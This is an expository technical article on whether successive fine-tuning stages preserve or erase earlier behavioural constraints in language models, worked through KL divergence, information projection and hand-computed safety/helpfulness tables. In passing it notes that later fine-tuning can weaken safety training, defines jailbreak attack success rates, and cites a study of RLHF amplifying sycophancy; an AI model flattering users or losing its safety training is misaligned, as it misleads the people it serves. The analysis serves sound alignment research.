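# When successive rounds of fine-tuning preserve or erase earlier behavioural constraints

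## Training a model in stages, and what it means for a constraint to survive

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further, usually on a much smaller and more carefully chosen body of text than the original. Developers do it in rounds. One round may make the model refuse harmful requests more often, another may make its answers more useful, and a later one may shorten them or change their tone. All of these rounds adjust the same weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine the model's output), so a later round can undo part of what an earlier one achieved. Later rounds can weaken safety training even when their data have nothing to do with safety.

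Two questions about a sequence of fine-tuning rounds are easy to confuse: whether the order of the rounds affects the final model, and whether the effect of an early round lasts to the end. The theory of information projection, which concerns the smallest change to a probability distribution that makes it satisfy a given condition, gives exact answers to both in idealised cases. Applying it to real models requires some vocabulary and some idea of how chat models are made.

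### How a chat model is made

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large collection of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it might continue with more questions about capitals.

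Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model to answer prompts. People or other models write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the model on them with the same next-token objective used in pretraining, normally computing the loss only on the answer tokens.

The next stage, preference optimisation, trains the model on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The language model then generates answers, and the training algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but doesn't need a reward model or newly generated answers. It adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one,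 compared with a frozen copy of the model from the start of the round.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the reward model with a program. For example, the program may compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run the tests for a piece of code, and answers that pass earn the reward.

Training recipes have grown longer. In 2022, OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, whose methods ChatGPT later used, on roughly ten thousand supervised examples and then applied RLHF. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, on about a million supervised examples, about a million preference pairs and some ten thousand prompts with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on supervised examples, then with reinforcement learning, then in a second supervised round on about 800,000 samples, and then with reinforcement learning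 again. By 2026, according to Lambert, leading models go through many rounds of training, and some developers train separate specialist models and combine them at the end.

*ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents such a pipeline as a chain, π₀ → π₁ → … → π_K, where π₀ is the base model. Each arrow is a *stage*, a round of fine-tuning that starts from the model the previous round produced and has its own data and objective, which in this paper are prompts and a reward. The chain ends with a safety stage just before deployment, so none of the developer's own later stages can weaken the safety training.

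A constraint that a developer trains into a model may also have to survive the customer's fine-tuning. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, describe fine-tuning for a particular task as now routine for ordinary users, and much of it starts from models that have already been through post-training. Some companies go much further. Thomson Reuters, as Lorica reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* (2026), takes a model with public weights, continues its pretraining on company data and then adds several more stages. OpenAI is leaving the fine-tuning market, and an email quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* gives existing active customers until 6 January 2027 to start new training jobs. Anyone who holds a model's weights can still add stages, but will seldom have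 the data the developer used in the earlier ones.

### Constraints as averages

A chat model usually gives different answers when asked the same thing twice, because it assigns a probability to every possible answer and the software draws one. For theoretical purposes, the model is this assignment of probabilities. *InfAlign* (2024) defines it as a conditional distribution π(· | x), which gives the probability of each answer y to a prompt x.

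A *behavioural constraint* is a requirement on how often the answers have some property. Let f(x, y) be the property's value for answer y to prompt x, for example 1 if y is a refusal and 0 otherwise. E[f] is the average of f over prompts drawn from a fixed set and answers drawn from the model. The constraint takes the form E[f] = c or E[f] ≥ c, for some constant c.

For safety, f might be 1 when the model refuses and 0 otherwise, with E[f] ≥ 0.9 over a set of harmful requests. For helpfulness, f could be 1 when the answer does what the user asked and 0 otherwise, with E[f] ≥ 0.8 over ordinary requests. For style, f could be the number of words in the answer, with E[f] = 150.

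*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) shows that an average over a model's outputs can express constraints on individual texts and on the distribution as a whole. One example is a model whose outputs are all about sports (an average of 1) and half of whose outputs mention a female character (an average of 0.5). The average of 1 amounts to a rule for each text, but no single text can satisfy or break the average of 0.5.

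A constraint is defined by its set of prompts as well as by f. Some chat models of 2023 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which is an ordinary request to stop a program. Refusal is desirable on some prompts and undesirable on others, so a safety constraint and a helpfulness constraint can place opposite demands on nearly the same behaviour.

### KL divergence and the reference model

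To say how much a stage has changed a model, the literature mostly uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same answers it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ),

the average, over answers drawn from p, of the logarithm of how much more probable p makes them than q does. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

Answers to a harmful prompt can be sorted into refusals and everything else. Suppose q refuses half the time and p nine times in ten. With natural logarithms, D(p‖q) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37, while D(q‖p) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. The divergence is therefore not symmetric, and the gap can be extreme. If p always refuses, D(p‖q) is only log 2 ≈ 0.69, but D(q‖p) is infinite because q produces answers that have zero probability under p.

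Reinforcement learning on language models commonly includes a penalty built from this quantity. Developers keep a frozen *reference model*, the model from which the stage penalises departure, and maximise

E[r] − β D(π‖π_ref),

where r is the reward and β sets the price of moving away. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what goes wrong without the second term. The best possible model for reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on a handful if several tie, and the variety of the original is gone. With the penalty the optimum is milder: multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. This is an *exponential tilt* of the reference. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the objective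 is the same for RLHF and for checkable tasks, which differ only in where r comes from, and that the algorithms in actual use optimise approximations to it.

In the two-outcome example, refusals earn a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and the reference model refuses half the time. The optimal model refuses 73% of the time at β = 1 and 90% at β = 0.455, approaching 100% as β shrinks towards zero.

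A KL penalty gives earlier constraints only limited protection, and developers of reasoning models have often dropped it. The reference model is most often the one that supervised fine-tuning produced, though Lambert notes that it can also be a later checkpoint. If the reference is the model from the previous stage, the penalty does not keep the new model close to the one from two stages ago. Developers also compute the penalty on the current stage's prompts. In a stage that trains only on arithmetic, a change in how the model responds to requests for malware does not increase the penalty.

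### Targets, rewards and examples

A stage can *meet a target* by finding, among all models with E[f] = c, the one closest to the starting model in KL divergence. Khalifa and colleagues set up their problem this way. A stage can also *maximise a penalised reward*, as above. DPO belongs in this group because its loss derives from the same optimum. Or a stage can *imitate examples*, as supervised fine-tuning does.

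All of these might raise a model's refusal rate from 50% to 90%, but they differ in how the result depends on the starting rate and in what else they change. If the model starts at 20%, a target of 90% still yields 90%, whereas the penalised reward with β = 0.455 reaches only 69%, because it multiplies the odds of refusal by nine whatever the starting rate. Imitating a data set in which 90% of answers are refusals leads to 90% from either starting point, given enough data and a flexible enough network, but the model also learns everything else in the data, including the wording, length and tone of the refusals. The nearest model that meets the target would keep the relative frequencies of different refusal wordings exactly as they were.

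Korbak and colleagues describe both reward maximisation and imitation as ways of minimising a KL divergence, but in opposite directions. Maximising a penalised reward minimises D(π‖π*), where π* is the tilted reference, and averages over the model's own answers. Imitation minimises D(π_data‖π), which averages over the examples and contains no reference model. The earlier model enters an imitation stage only as the starting point for optimisation, so a theory that describes only optima gives little information about how much of that model remains. Results on information projection therefore apply most directly to targets, in a modified form to penalised rewards, and to supervised fine-tuning only with further assumptions. This limits their usefulness, because the standard pipeline consists almost entirely of rewards and examples.

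### Preserving and commuting

Suppose stage A trains a model to meet a constraint, such as refusing at least 90% of harmful requests, and stage B then trains it further. Stage B *preserves* the constraint if the model still meets it afterwards. The two stages *commute* if the final model assigns the same probability to each answer whichever stage comes first.

Neither property implies the other. For example, two stages can commute even though the constraint doesn't survive. Suppose a model refuses half of all harmful requests. Stage A rewards refusals strongly enough to multiply their odds by nine, which on its own would raise the refusal rate to 90%. Stage B rewards the opposite just as strongly, dividing the odds by nine. The model ends at 50% in either order, so the stages commute, but the constraint added by A is lost.

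For the converse, let A be a target stage that moves a model to the nearest one with at least 90% refusals and leaves it alone if it already meets this target. Let B reward refusals, again multiplying their odds by nine. Starting from 50% refusals, A then B raises the rate to 90% and then to almost 99%. With B first, the rate rises to 90% and A changes nothing. The constraint holds after both sequences, but the final models differ.

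Training runs with different random seeds produce different models even when the stages come in the same order, so experimenters compare the models' scores. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) did this in *Composable Interventions for Language Models* for knowledge editing, compression and unlearning, which alter a finished model in other ways than the stages described here. They defined order-free error as how far an intervention's own score falls short of perfect when a second intervention is also applied, and order sensitivity as the absolute difference in that score between the two orders. A large order sensitivity, beyond the noise between runs, shows that the two procedures do not commute, but a value of zero does not prove that they do, because two quite different models can get the same score.

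### How researchers measure the loss

The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful prompts that the model declines, which is E[f] as defined above. A model that refuses everything would score 100%, so some benchmarks include harmless prompts as a check. XSTest, for instance, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. A model can also respond safely without refusing, by explaining the dangers and pointing to help while supplying nothing usable.

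A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, and the *attack success rate* is the share of jailbreak attempts that produce a harmful answer. A person or an automated evaluator has to judge which answers count as harmful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) finds that the evaluator's design matters even when the underlying judge model stays the same, and that every false positive counts a failed attack as a success.

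*Judge scores* come from a model trained or prompted to label answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) gave fine-tuned models 1,840 harmful prompts from several benchmarks and used two judges. One labelled whether the answer complied with the request, and the other, Meta's Llama Guard 3, labelled whether it was harmful. The two can support different conclusions about the same model. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models gave single-letter replies to harmful requests, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe, even though it was the models' ability to answer that had deteriorated. Fraser and colleagues add that safety scores move with seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up, so a small drop after a single run is weak evidence.

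The *reward margin* needs no generated answers. Following Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, take a prompt with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, and compute

β [ log( π(y_w)/π(y_l) ) − log( π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l) ) ].

If the reference model makes the preferred answer twice as probable as the rejected one and the trained model makes it eight times as probable, the margin at β = 0.1 is 0.1 × log 4 ≈ 0.14. Relative preference accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, counting ties as half, and 50% is neutral. Bhandari and colleagues train each stage with the previous stage's model as the reference, but they evaluate every stage against the original model because a changing reference would shift the zero point and make the margins incomparable across stages.

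The margin compares the probabilities of two fixed texts that the model may almost never produce, so it is not a behavioural constraint in the sense used here. A later stage can therefore leave the margin on safety pairs intact, or widen it, while the refusal rate on the same prompts falls.

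## Information projection: meeting one constraint at a time

*I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (Csiszár, 1975) established most of the theory behind target stages, which move a model to the nearest one that meets a constraint. The tutorial *Information Theory and Statistics* (Csiszár and Shields, 2004) proves the main results for distributions over finitely many outcomes. The finite case is enough here because a model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum answer length has finitely many possible answers.

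Let q be the starting model and C the set of all distributions p with E_p[f] = c. The *information projection* of q onto C is the member r of C with the smallest divergence from q:

r = arg min D(p‖q) over all p in C.

If there are several constraints, C contains the distributions that meet all of them. The projection exists and is unique if C is not empty and q gives every answer a nonzero probability.

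### The form of the nearest model

Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool for minimising under constraints, give the form of r in a few lines, as Tulsiani shows in *Information and Coding Theory* (2025). Add one term for the requirement that probabilities sum to one and another for the constraint:

Σ p(y) log( p(y)/q(y) ) + λ₀ ( Σ p(y) − 1 ) + λ₁ ( Σ p(y) f(y) − c ).

At the minimum the derivative with respect to each p(y) is zero, so log(p(y)/q(y)) + 1 + λ₀ + λ₁ f(y) = 0. Writing θ for −λ₁ and collecting the constants in Z gives

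r(y) = q(y) exp(θ f(y)) / Z.

This is an exponential tilt, like the optimum of a KL-penalised reward, except that θ takes whatever value makes the average equal c instead of being fixed at 1/β. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) describes tilting as the way to enforce an average with the least information. For the KL-penalised reward, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the rise in average reward is exactly β times the sum of the two divergences, D(π‖π_ref) + D(π_ref‖π). In the earlier example, where refusals rose from 50% to 90% at β = 0.455, this gives 0.455 × (0.37 + 0.51) ≈ 0.40, which matches the rise in the refusal rate.

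No finite θ reaches a target of 100%. In that case, the projection removes every answer that lacks the property and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the constraint is an average over many prompts, all the prompts share one θ, but each has its own Z because the probabilities of its answers must sum to one.

For a single prompt and a yes-or-no property with probability s under q, the projection's tilt multiplies the probability of every answer that has the property by c/s, and that of every other answer by (1 − c)/(1 − s).

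### The Pythagorean identity

Take any p in C and compare its divergence from q with its divergence from r:

D(p‖q) − D(p‖r) = Σ p(y) log( r(y)/q(y) ) = θ E_p[f] − log Z = θc − log Z.

The right-hand side is the same for every p in C, because they all have the same average of f. Setting p = r shows that it equals D(r‖q). Hence, for every p in C,

D(p‖q) = D(p‖r) + D(r‖q).

This is the *Pythagorean identity*, with KL divergence in place of squared distance and r as the foot of the perpendicular from q to C.

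The derivation depends on every member of C having exactly the same average. A constraint such as "at least 90% refusals" allows different averages. Its set is still convex, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member, and for convex sets an inequality survives. Move from r towards some other member p by mixing in a little of p. Since r is the nearest point to q, the divergence from q cannot start to fall, and its initial slope works out as D(p‖q) − D(p‖r) − D(r‖q). So

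D(p‖q) ≥ D(p‖r) + D(r‖q).

If the constraint is an equality, a small step from r in the opposite direction also stays inside C, so the slope must be zero, which restores the identity. If the constraint is "at least 90% refusals", that backward step would take refusals below 90% and leave C.

The gap between D(p‖q) and D(p‖r) + D(r‖q) can be large. If q refuses half the time and the constraint requires at least 90% refusals, the nearest acceptable model r refuses exactly 90% of the time. For a model p that always refuses, D(p‖q) ≈ 0.693, while D(p‖r) + D(r‖q) ≈ 0.105 + 0.368 = 0.473.

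### Adding a constraint to a model that already meets one

Suppose C contains the models with 90% safe answers, and C′ contains the models in C that also have 90% helpful answers. *Transitivity* means that projecting q onto C and then projecting the result onto C′ gives the same model as projecting q directly onto C′.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Let r be the projection of q onto C. Any p in C′ is also in C, so the Pythagorean identity applies to it: D(p‖q) = D(p‖r) + D(r‖q).
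2. The term D(r‖q) does not depend on p. Over C′, therefore, D(p‖q) and D(p‖r) differ by a constant.
3. Two functions that differ by a constant have the same minimiser. The point of C′ nearest to q is also the point of C′ nearest to r.

C′ only needs to be convex, but the identity must hold with equality for C. According to *Information Theory and Statistics*, within a broad family of divergences that includes the chi-squared and total variation distances, only KL divergence has transitive projections.

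Transitivity requires C′ to lie inside C, so the later fine-tuning stage must impose the old constraint as well as the new one. Transitivity does not apply to a helpfulness stage that requires only 90% helpful answers, because the set it projects onto includes models with almost no safe answers.

An intermediate stop makes no difference in one other case, when two successive stages set different targets for the same property. Raising refusals to 70% and then to 90% gives the same model as going straight to 90%, because all these models lie on a single curve of tilts of q, and only one point on that curve has 90% refusals.

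Khalifa and colleagues applied transitivity to language models. A reviewer had asked whether their method could add new constraints without starting again, and they proved in an appendix that it could. To find the tilt, they draw samples from the original model, weight them by exp(θf), and adjust θ until the weighted averages match the targets. This gives a formula for the best distribution but no way to generate text from it, so they train a network to approximate it.

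They tested the method on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In 17 experiments with yes-or-no requirements, such as containing the word "Paris", training on the reward alone moved the model far from GPT-2 and made its output repetitive. Training with a KL-penalised reward was slightly better than their method at meeting the requirements, but it produced less varied texts. When the text had to be very positive, the penalised model produced the same sentence 4,418 times in 10,000 samples.

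Targets on averages were harder to reach. In a GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia, 7.4% of the generated biographies were about women. With a target of 50%, training raised the share to roughly 36%. When Khalifa and colleagues set targets of 100% scientists and 50% women, the trained model produced 75% scientists and 29% women. The exact projection would meet both targets by definition, so the shortfall comes from the numerical approximations. Khalifa and colleagues say the main difficulty is training a network to match the formula.

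That shortfall also weakens the case for adding constraints incrementally. The exact old projection is at least as close to the new one as the original model is, so a model that approximates the old projection ought to be a better starting point than the original. Khalifa and colleagues point out that they cannot prove this for a trained network, because it only approximates the projection. Their experiments support the projection method, but they imposed all constraints together and so did not test adding them incrementally.

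### Four kinds of answer and two targets

An example small enough to compute by hand shows what happens when the later stage imposes only its own constraint. The possible answers to a single prompt fall into four kinds, according to whether they are safe and whether they are helpful. The base model gives these kinds probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. The target is 90% safe answers in the safety stage and 90% helpful answers in the helpfulness stage. Each stage is an exact information projection that ignores the other's target.

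| Model | Safe, helpful | Safe, unhelpful | Unsafe, helpful | Unsafe, unhelpful | Total safe | Total helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 50% | 60% |
| Safety only | 0.360 | 0.540 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 90% | 44% |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 0.736 | 0.096 | 0.164 | 0.004 | 83.3% | 90% |
| Helpfulness only | 0.300 | 0.075 | 0.600 | 0.025 | 37.5% | 90% |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 0.720 | 0.180 | 0.096 | 0.004 | 90% | 81.6% |
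| Both constraints at once | 0.802 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.002 | 90% | 90% |

The safety stage multiplies the safe entries by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the unsafe ones by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The share of helpful answers within each group stays the same, at 40% for safe answers and 80% for unsafe ones. But safe answers now make up 90% of the total, so overall helpfulness falls from 60% to 44%.

The helpfulness stage then multiplies the helpful entries by 0.9/0.44 ≈ 2.05 and the unhelpful ones by 0.1/0.56 ≈ 0.18. At that point 82% of helpful answers are safe, compared with 96% of unhelpful ones, so shifting probability towards the helpful group lowers safety to 83.3%. In the other order, the final safety stage reaches its target but lowers helpfulness to 81.6%. The two stages do not commute, and neither order preserves the earlier constraint. The next section gives the general conditions under which stages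 commute and those under which an earlier constraint is preserved.

The last row of the table is the *joint projection*, the nearest model to the base that meets both targets. Its entries follow from a quantity that neither stage can change. Multiply the probabilities of the first and fourth kinds and divide by the product of the other two. For the base this gives (0.2 × 0.1)/(0.3 × 0.4) = 1/6, and rescaling all safe or all helpful answers leaves the ratio alone. If x is the probability of a safe and helpful answer in the joint projection, the two targets fix the other entries at 0.9 − x, 0.9 − x and x − 0.8, so

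x(x − 0.8)/(0.9 − x)² = 1/6,

which gives x ≈ 0.802.

By transitivity, a developer can also reach the joint projection in two stages, by training for safety first and then for both targets together. Among equally helpful answers, the safety stage alone multiplies the odds of a safe answer by 9. In the joint projection that multiplier is about 16.4, so the second stage has to raise the odds by a further factor of 1.8 to hold safety at 90% while helpfulness rises. The old values of θ are valid starting values, but in general the old constraint needs a new value of θ when another constraint is added. This contradicts a remark by Khalifa and colleagues that the old values can carry over directly.

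### Repeating the two stages

Another way to reach the joint projection is to alternate repeatedly between projecting onto the safety target and projecting onto the helpfulness target, imposing only one constraint at each stage.

| Step | Safe, helpful | Safe, unhelpful | Unsafe, helpful | Unsafe, unhelpful | Total safe | Total helpful | Divergence of the joint projection from this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
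| Base | 0.2000 | 0.3000 | 0.4000 | 0.1000 | 50.00% | 60.00% | 0.8585 |
| 1. Safety | 0.3600 | 0.5400 | 0.0800 | 0.0200 | 90.00% | 44.00% | 0.4904 |
| 2. Helpfulness | 0.7364 | 0.0964 | 0.1636 | 0.0036 | 83.28% | 90.00% | 0.0187 |
| 3. Safety | 0.7958 | 0.1042 | 0.0979 | 0.0021 | 90.00% | 89.37% | 0.0002 |
| 4. Helpfulness | 0.8014 | 0.0980 | 0.0986 | 0.0020 | 89.94% | 90.00% | below 0.0001 |
| Limit | 0.8020 | 0.0980 | 0.0980 | 0.0020 | 90.00% | 90.00% | 0 |

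After two full rounds, safety is within 0.1 percentage points of its target. Starting with helpfulness leads to the same limit, so the order stops mattering after enough rounds.

Statisticians have long used this procedure to adjust tables of counts to known row and column totals. In his slides *Iterative Algorithms with an Information Geometry Background*, Csiszár traces it to Kruithof in 1937 and to Deming and Stephan in 1940. He credits Ireland and Kullback with observing in 1968 that each adjustment is an information projection. Csiszár's 1975 paper proves that the procedure converges for any finite number of equality constraints on a finite set of outcomes, provided that some distribution satisfies all of them and gives positive probability only to outcomes that are possible under the starting distribution.

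The argument relies on the Pythagorean identity at nearly every step. Let p₀ = q, and let pₙ be the model after n projections.

1. Take any p that meets all the constraints. It belongs to the set used at every step, so D(p‖pₙ₋₁) = D(p‖pₙ) + D(pₙ‖pₙ₋₁). No projection ever increases the divergence of an acceptable model p from the current one.
2. Adding these equations over the first N steps gives D(p‖q) = D(p‖p_N) + Σ D(pₙ‖pₙ₋₁), with the sum running from n = 1 to N.
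3. The left-hand side is a fixed finite number, so the sum of the step sizes is bounded and the steps shrink to zero.
4. Since there are finitely many outcomes, some subsequence of the models converges to a limit p′. The steps shrink to zero, so the models just after those in the subsequence converge to p′ too. Every full round visits every constraint set, and therefore p′ meets all the constraints.
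5. Apply step 1 to p′ itself. D(p′‖p_N) never rises and tends to zero along the subsequence, so it tends to zero along the whole sequence. The models converge to p′.
6. In the limit, step 2 becomes D(p‖q) = D(p‖p′) + Σ D(pₙ‖pₙ₋₁), with the sum now over all steps. Putting p = p′ shows that the sum equals D(p′‖q). So D(p‖q) = D(p‖p′) + D(p′‖q) for every acceptable p, which makes p′ the nearest acceptable model to q.

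In the example, the divergence of the joint projection from the base is 0.8585, and the successive steps account for 0.3681, 0.4718, 0.0184 and 0.0002 of it. Running each stage once, as is usual, covers the first two steps, or 98% of the total. The remaining divergence is only 2% of the total, but it corresponds to a fall of nearly seven percentage points in safety.

### Constraints of the "at least" kind

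Developers usually want at least 90% safe answers, rather than exactly 90%. Replacing the exact target with a minimum doesn't change the result in the four-answer example, because every stage in the cycle starts with its own average below the target and has to raise it.

In general, though, cycling through "at least" constraints reaches an acceptable model that need not be the nearest one. Steps 1 to 5 of the convergence proof work with the inequality for convex sets, so the models still converge to one that meets every constraint, but step 6, which shows that this model is the nearest, needs the equality.

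Bhattacharya (2006), in *An Iterative Procedure for General Probability Measures to Obtain I-Projections*, gives a counterexample in which projecting onto one constraint at a time misses the nearest distribution that satisfies them all. The starting distribution is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the averages of x and x² must each be at least 0.7. Since x² never exceeds x on this interval, the constraint on x² implies the one on x. The nearest distribution has a density proportional to exp(3.932x²), with no separate tilt for x. Cycling through the constraints, starting with the one on x, instead ends at a density proportional to exp(2.672x + 1.943x²). The tilt for x is unnecessary, but no later step removes it because both constraints already hold.

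The same can happen with safety and helpfulness if safe answers tend to be the helpful ones. Suppose a different starting model assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 to the four kinds of answer, and the targets are for at least 60% of answers to be safe and at least 90% to be helpful.

| Model | Safe, helpful | Safe, unhelpful | Unsafe, helpful | Unsafe, unhelpful | Total safe | Total helpful | Divergence from the start |
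|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Safety only | 0.480 | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0.320 | 60% | 56% | 0.020 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 0.771 | 0.027 | 0.129 | 0.073 | 79.9% | 90% | 0.380 |
| Nearest acceptable model | 0.720 | 0.020 | 0.180 | 0.080 | 74% | 90% | 0.368 |

The helpfulness stage alone would have raised safety to 74%, well past its target. Running the safety stage first adds a change that the final model doesn't need, and no later stage reverses it because the cycle stops once both constraints hold. With equality targets, the next safety stage would have lowered safety back to 60%. The extra change doesn't matter to a developer who cares only whether the earlier constraint still holds, but it leaves the model further from its starting point than necessary.

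Dykstra (1985), in *An Iterative Procedure for Obtaining I-Projections onto the Intersection of Convex Sets*, proposed a correction that finds the nearest model under general conditions. Before projecting onto a constraint for the second or any later time, remove the effect of the previous projection onto that same constraint. *Iterative Bregman Projections for Regularized Transportation Problems* (2014) writes this as a pair of multiplications. With L constraints in the cycle and Πₙ the projection at step n,

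pₙ = Πₙ( pₙ₋₁ · zₙ₋L ), and then zₙ = zₙ₋L · pₙ₋₁ / pₙ,

where every z starts at 1 and the operations apply to each answer separately.

In the table above, the safety stage multiplied safe answers by 1.2 and unsafe ones by 0.8. When the cycle returns to safety, Dykstra's method first divides those factors out. After rescaling, 72.6% of answers are safe, which is already above 60%, so the safety projection changes nothing. The method then divides out the earlier helpfulness factors, which recovers the starting model exactly, and projects that model onto the helpfulness target. This gives the nearest acceptable model after two rounds. Bhattacharya shows that with equality constraints the correction has no effect, so plain cycling is enough.

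The method is still used outside language modelling. *Probabilistic classification from possibilistic data* (2026) applies it to find the probability distribution closest to a given one among those compatible with imprecise information about the classes. In fine-tuning, the correction factor pₙ₋₁/pₙ is the ratio of an answer's probability just before a stage to its probability just after, so a developer would have to keep both checkpoints to compute it.

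## When the order of stages matters and when an earlier constraint survives

Developers usually run each stage once, instead of cycling through the constraints until all of them hold. Whether two single stages give the same result in either order, and whether the second preserves the constraint the first imposed, depends on what each stage optimises and how the two properties are related in the model. The example is again the four-answer base model, which gives probability 0.2 to safe and helpful answers, 0.3 to safe and unhelpful ones, 0.4 to unsafe and helpful ones, and 0.1 to unsafe and unhelpful ones.

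### Two targets

Philosophers of probability faced the same problem when studying how beliefs are revised. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence that makes an event more likely without making it certain. For a yes-no property and a single prompt, his rule is the same calculation as projecting onto a target. *Updating Subjective Probability* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1982) gives the conditions under which two such revisions produce the same result in either order.

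Suppose stage A trains a model until it meets a safety target, stage B trains it until it meets a helpfulness target, and running them in either order produces the same model. That model meets both targets, because each stage comes last in one of the orders. So when the order of two such stages does not matter, each preserves the other's constraint.

The model that both orders produce is also the joint projection. Each stage reweights the model it starts from by an exponential factor, so the final model is the base multiplied by exp(θ₁f + θ₂g) and rescaled, where f is 1 for safe answers and g is 1 for helpful ones. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof that such a model is closer to the base in KL divergence than any other model with the same averages of f and g.

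Conversely, if each order ends with both targets met, Diaconis and Zabell's first theorem shows that the two final models are the same. Meeting both targets in only one order is not enough, as an example with targets of 90% safe and 44% helpful shows. When the safety stage comes first, it happens to leave helpfulness at exactly 44%, so the helpfulness stage changes nothing and both targets hold. When the helpfulness stage comes first, the model ends at 90% safe but only 30% helpful. Diaconis and Zabell give a similar example.

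They also found a condition that can be checked using only the first stage of each sequence. The two orders give the same result if and only if the safety stage, applied to the base model, leaves the helpfulness rate unchanged and the helpfulness stage, applied to the base model, leaves the safety rate unchanged. With targets of 90% for both, the base model fails both parts of this condition, because the safety stage lowers helpfulness from 60% to 44% and the helpfulness stage lowers safety from 50% to 37.5%. Training for safety first multiplies the probability of a safe and helpful answer by 0.9/0.5 and then by 0.9/0.44, or about 3.68 in total. Training for helpfulness first multiplies it by 0.9/0.6 and then by 0.9/0.375, or 3.60 in total.

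In *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments*, Giffin and Caticha (2007) consider order dependence acceptable. They argue that an update should project onto the new constraint alone if it replaces the old one, and onto both if the old one remains in force. On this reading, running a helpfulness stage with no safety term amounts to treating the safety target as obsolete. The old target can still influence the result through the model it produced. Safety is 83.3% after both stages, compared with 37.5% after the helpfulness stage alone.

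### The covariance test

A developer would like to know before running a stage whether it will damage an earlier constraint. Write p for the current model and p′ for the model after the stage. If p′ produces only answers that p can also produce, then

E_p′[f] − E_p[f] = Σ p(y) f(y) · p′(y)/p(y) − E_p[f] = Cov_p( f, p′/p ).

Cov is the covariance, the average of a product minus the product of the averages. The last step works because the ratio p′/p averages one under p. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) uses the same fact to determine when pooling several distributions raises the average of a quantity that one of them favours.

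For a tilt towards g, the ratio is exp(θg)/Z, so the change in E[f] is

Cov_p( f, exp(θg) ) / Z.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this formula for KL-penalised rewards, with r/β in place of θg. When θ is small, exp(θg) is close to 1 + θg and Z is close to 1, and the change is approximately

θ · Cov_p(f, g).

A small tilt towards helpful answers lowers safety if the current model's safer answers tend to be less helpful. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* notes that, during a longer tilt, the covariance between helpfulness and safety under the distribution reached so far gives the rate at which safety changes at each point.

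After the safety stage, the four kinds of answer have probabilities 0.36, 0.54, 0.08 and 0.02. The covariance of safety and helpfulness is 0.36 − 0.9 × 0.44 = −0.036, and the variance of helpfulness is 0.44 × 0.56 ≈ 0.246. Each percentage point of helpfulness gained therefore lowers safety by 0.036/0.246 ≈ 0.146 points. Raising helpfulness from 44% to 90% lowers safety by 6.7 points, to 83.3%, which matches the full projection. The rule for small changes is exact here because helpfulness is a yes-no property. The helpfulness stage changes the mix of helpful and unhelpful answers but not the share of safe answers within either group, so the safety rate changes linearly with helpfulness.

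If safety and helpfulness are independent in the current model, the covariance of f with exp(θg) is zero for every θ, so a helpfulness stage does not change safety, however strong the stage is. Consider a base model that is also 50% safe and 60% helpful, but in which the two properties are independent. The probabilities of being safe and helpful, only safe, only helpful, and neither are 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. Two stages with targets of 90% change these to 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 in either order. Tilting towards one property keeps the two independent, so checking independence once in the base model is enough for any number of such stages.

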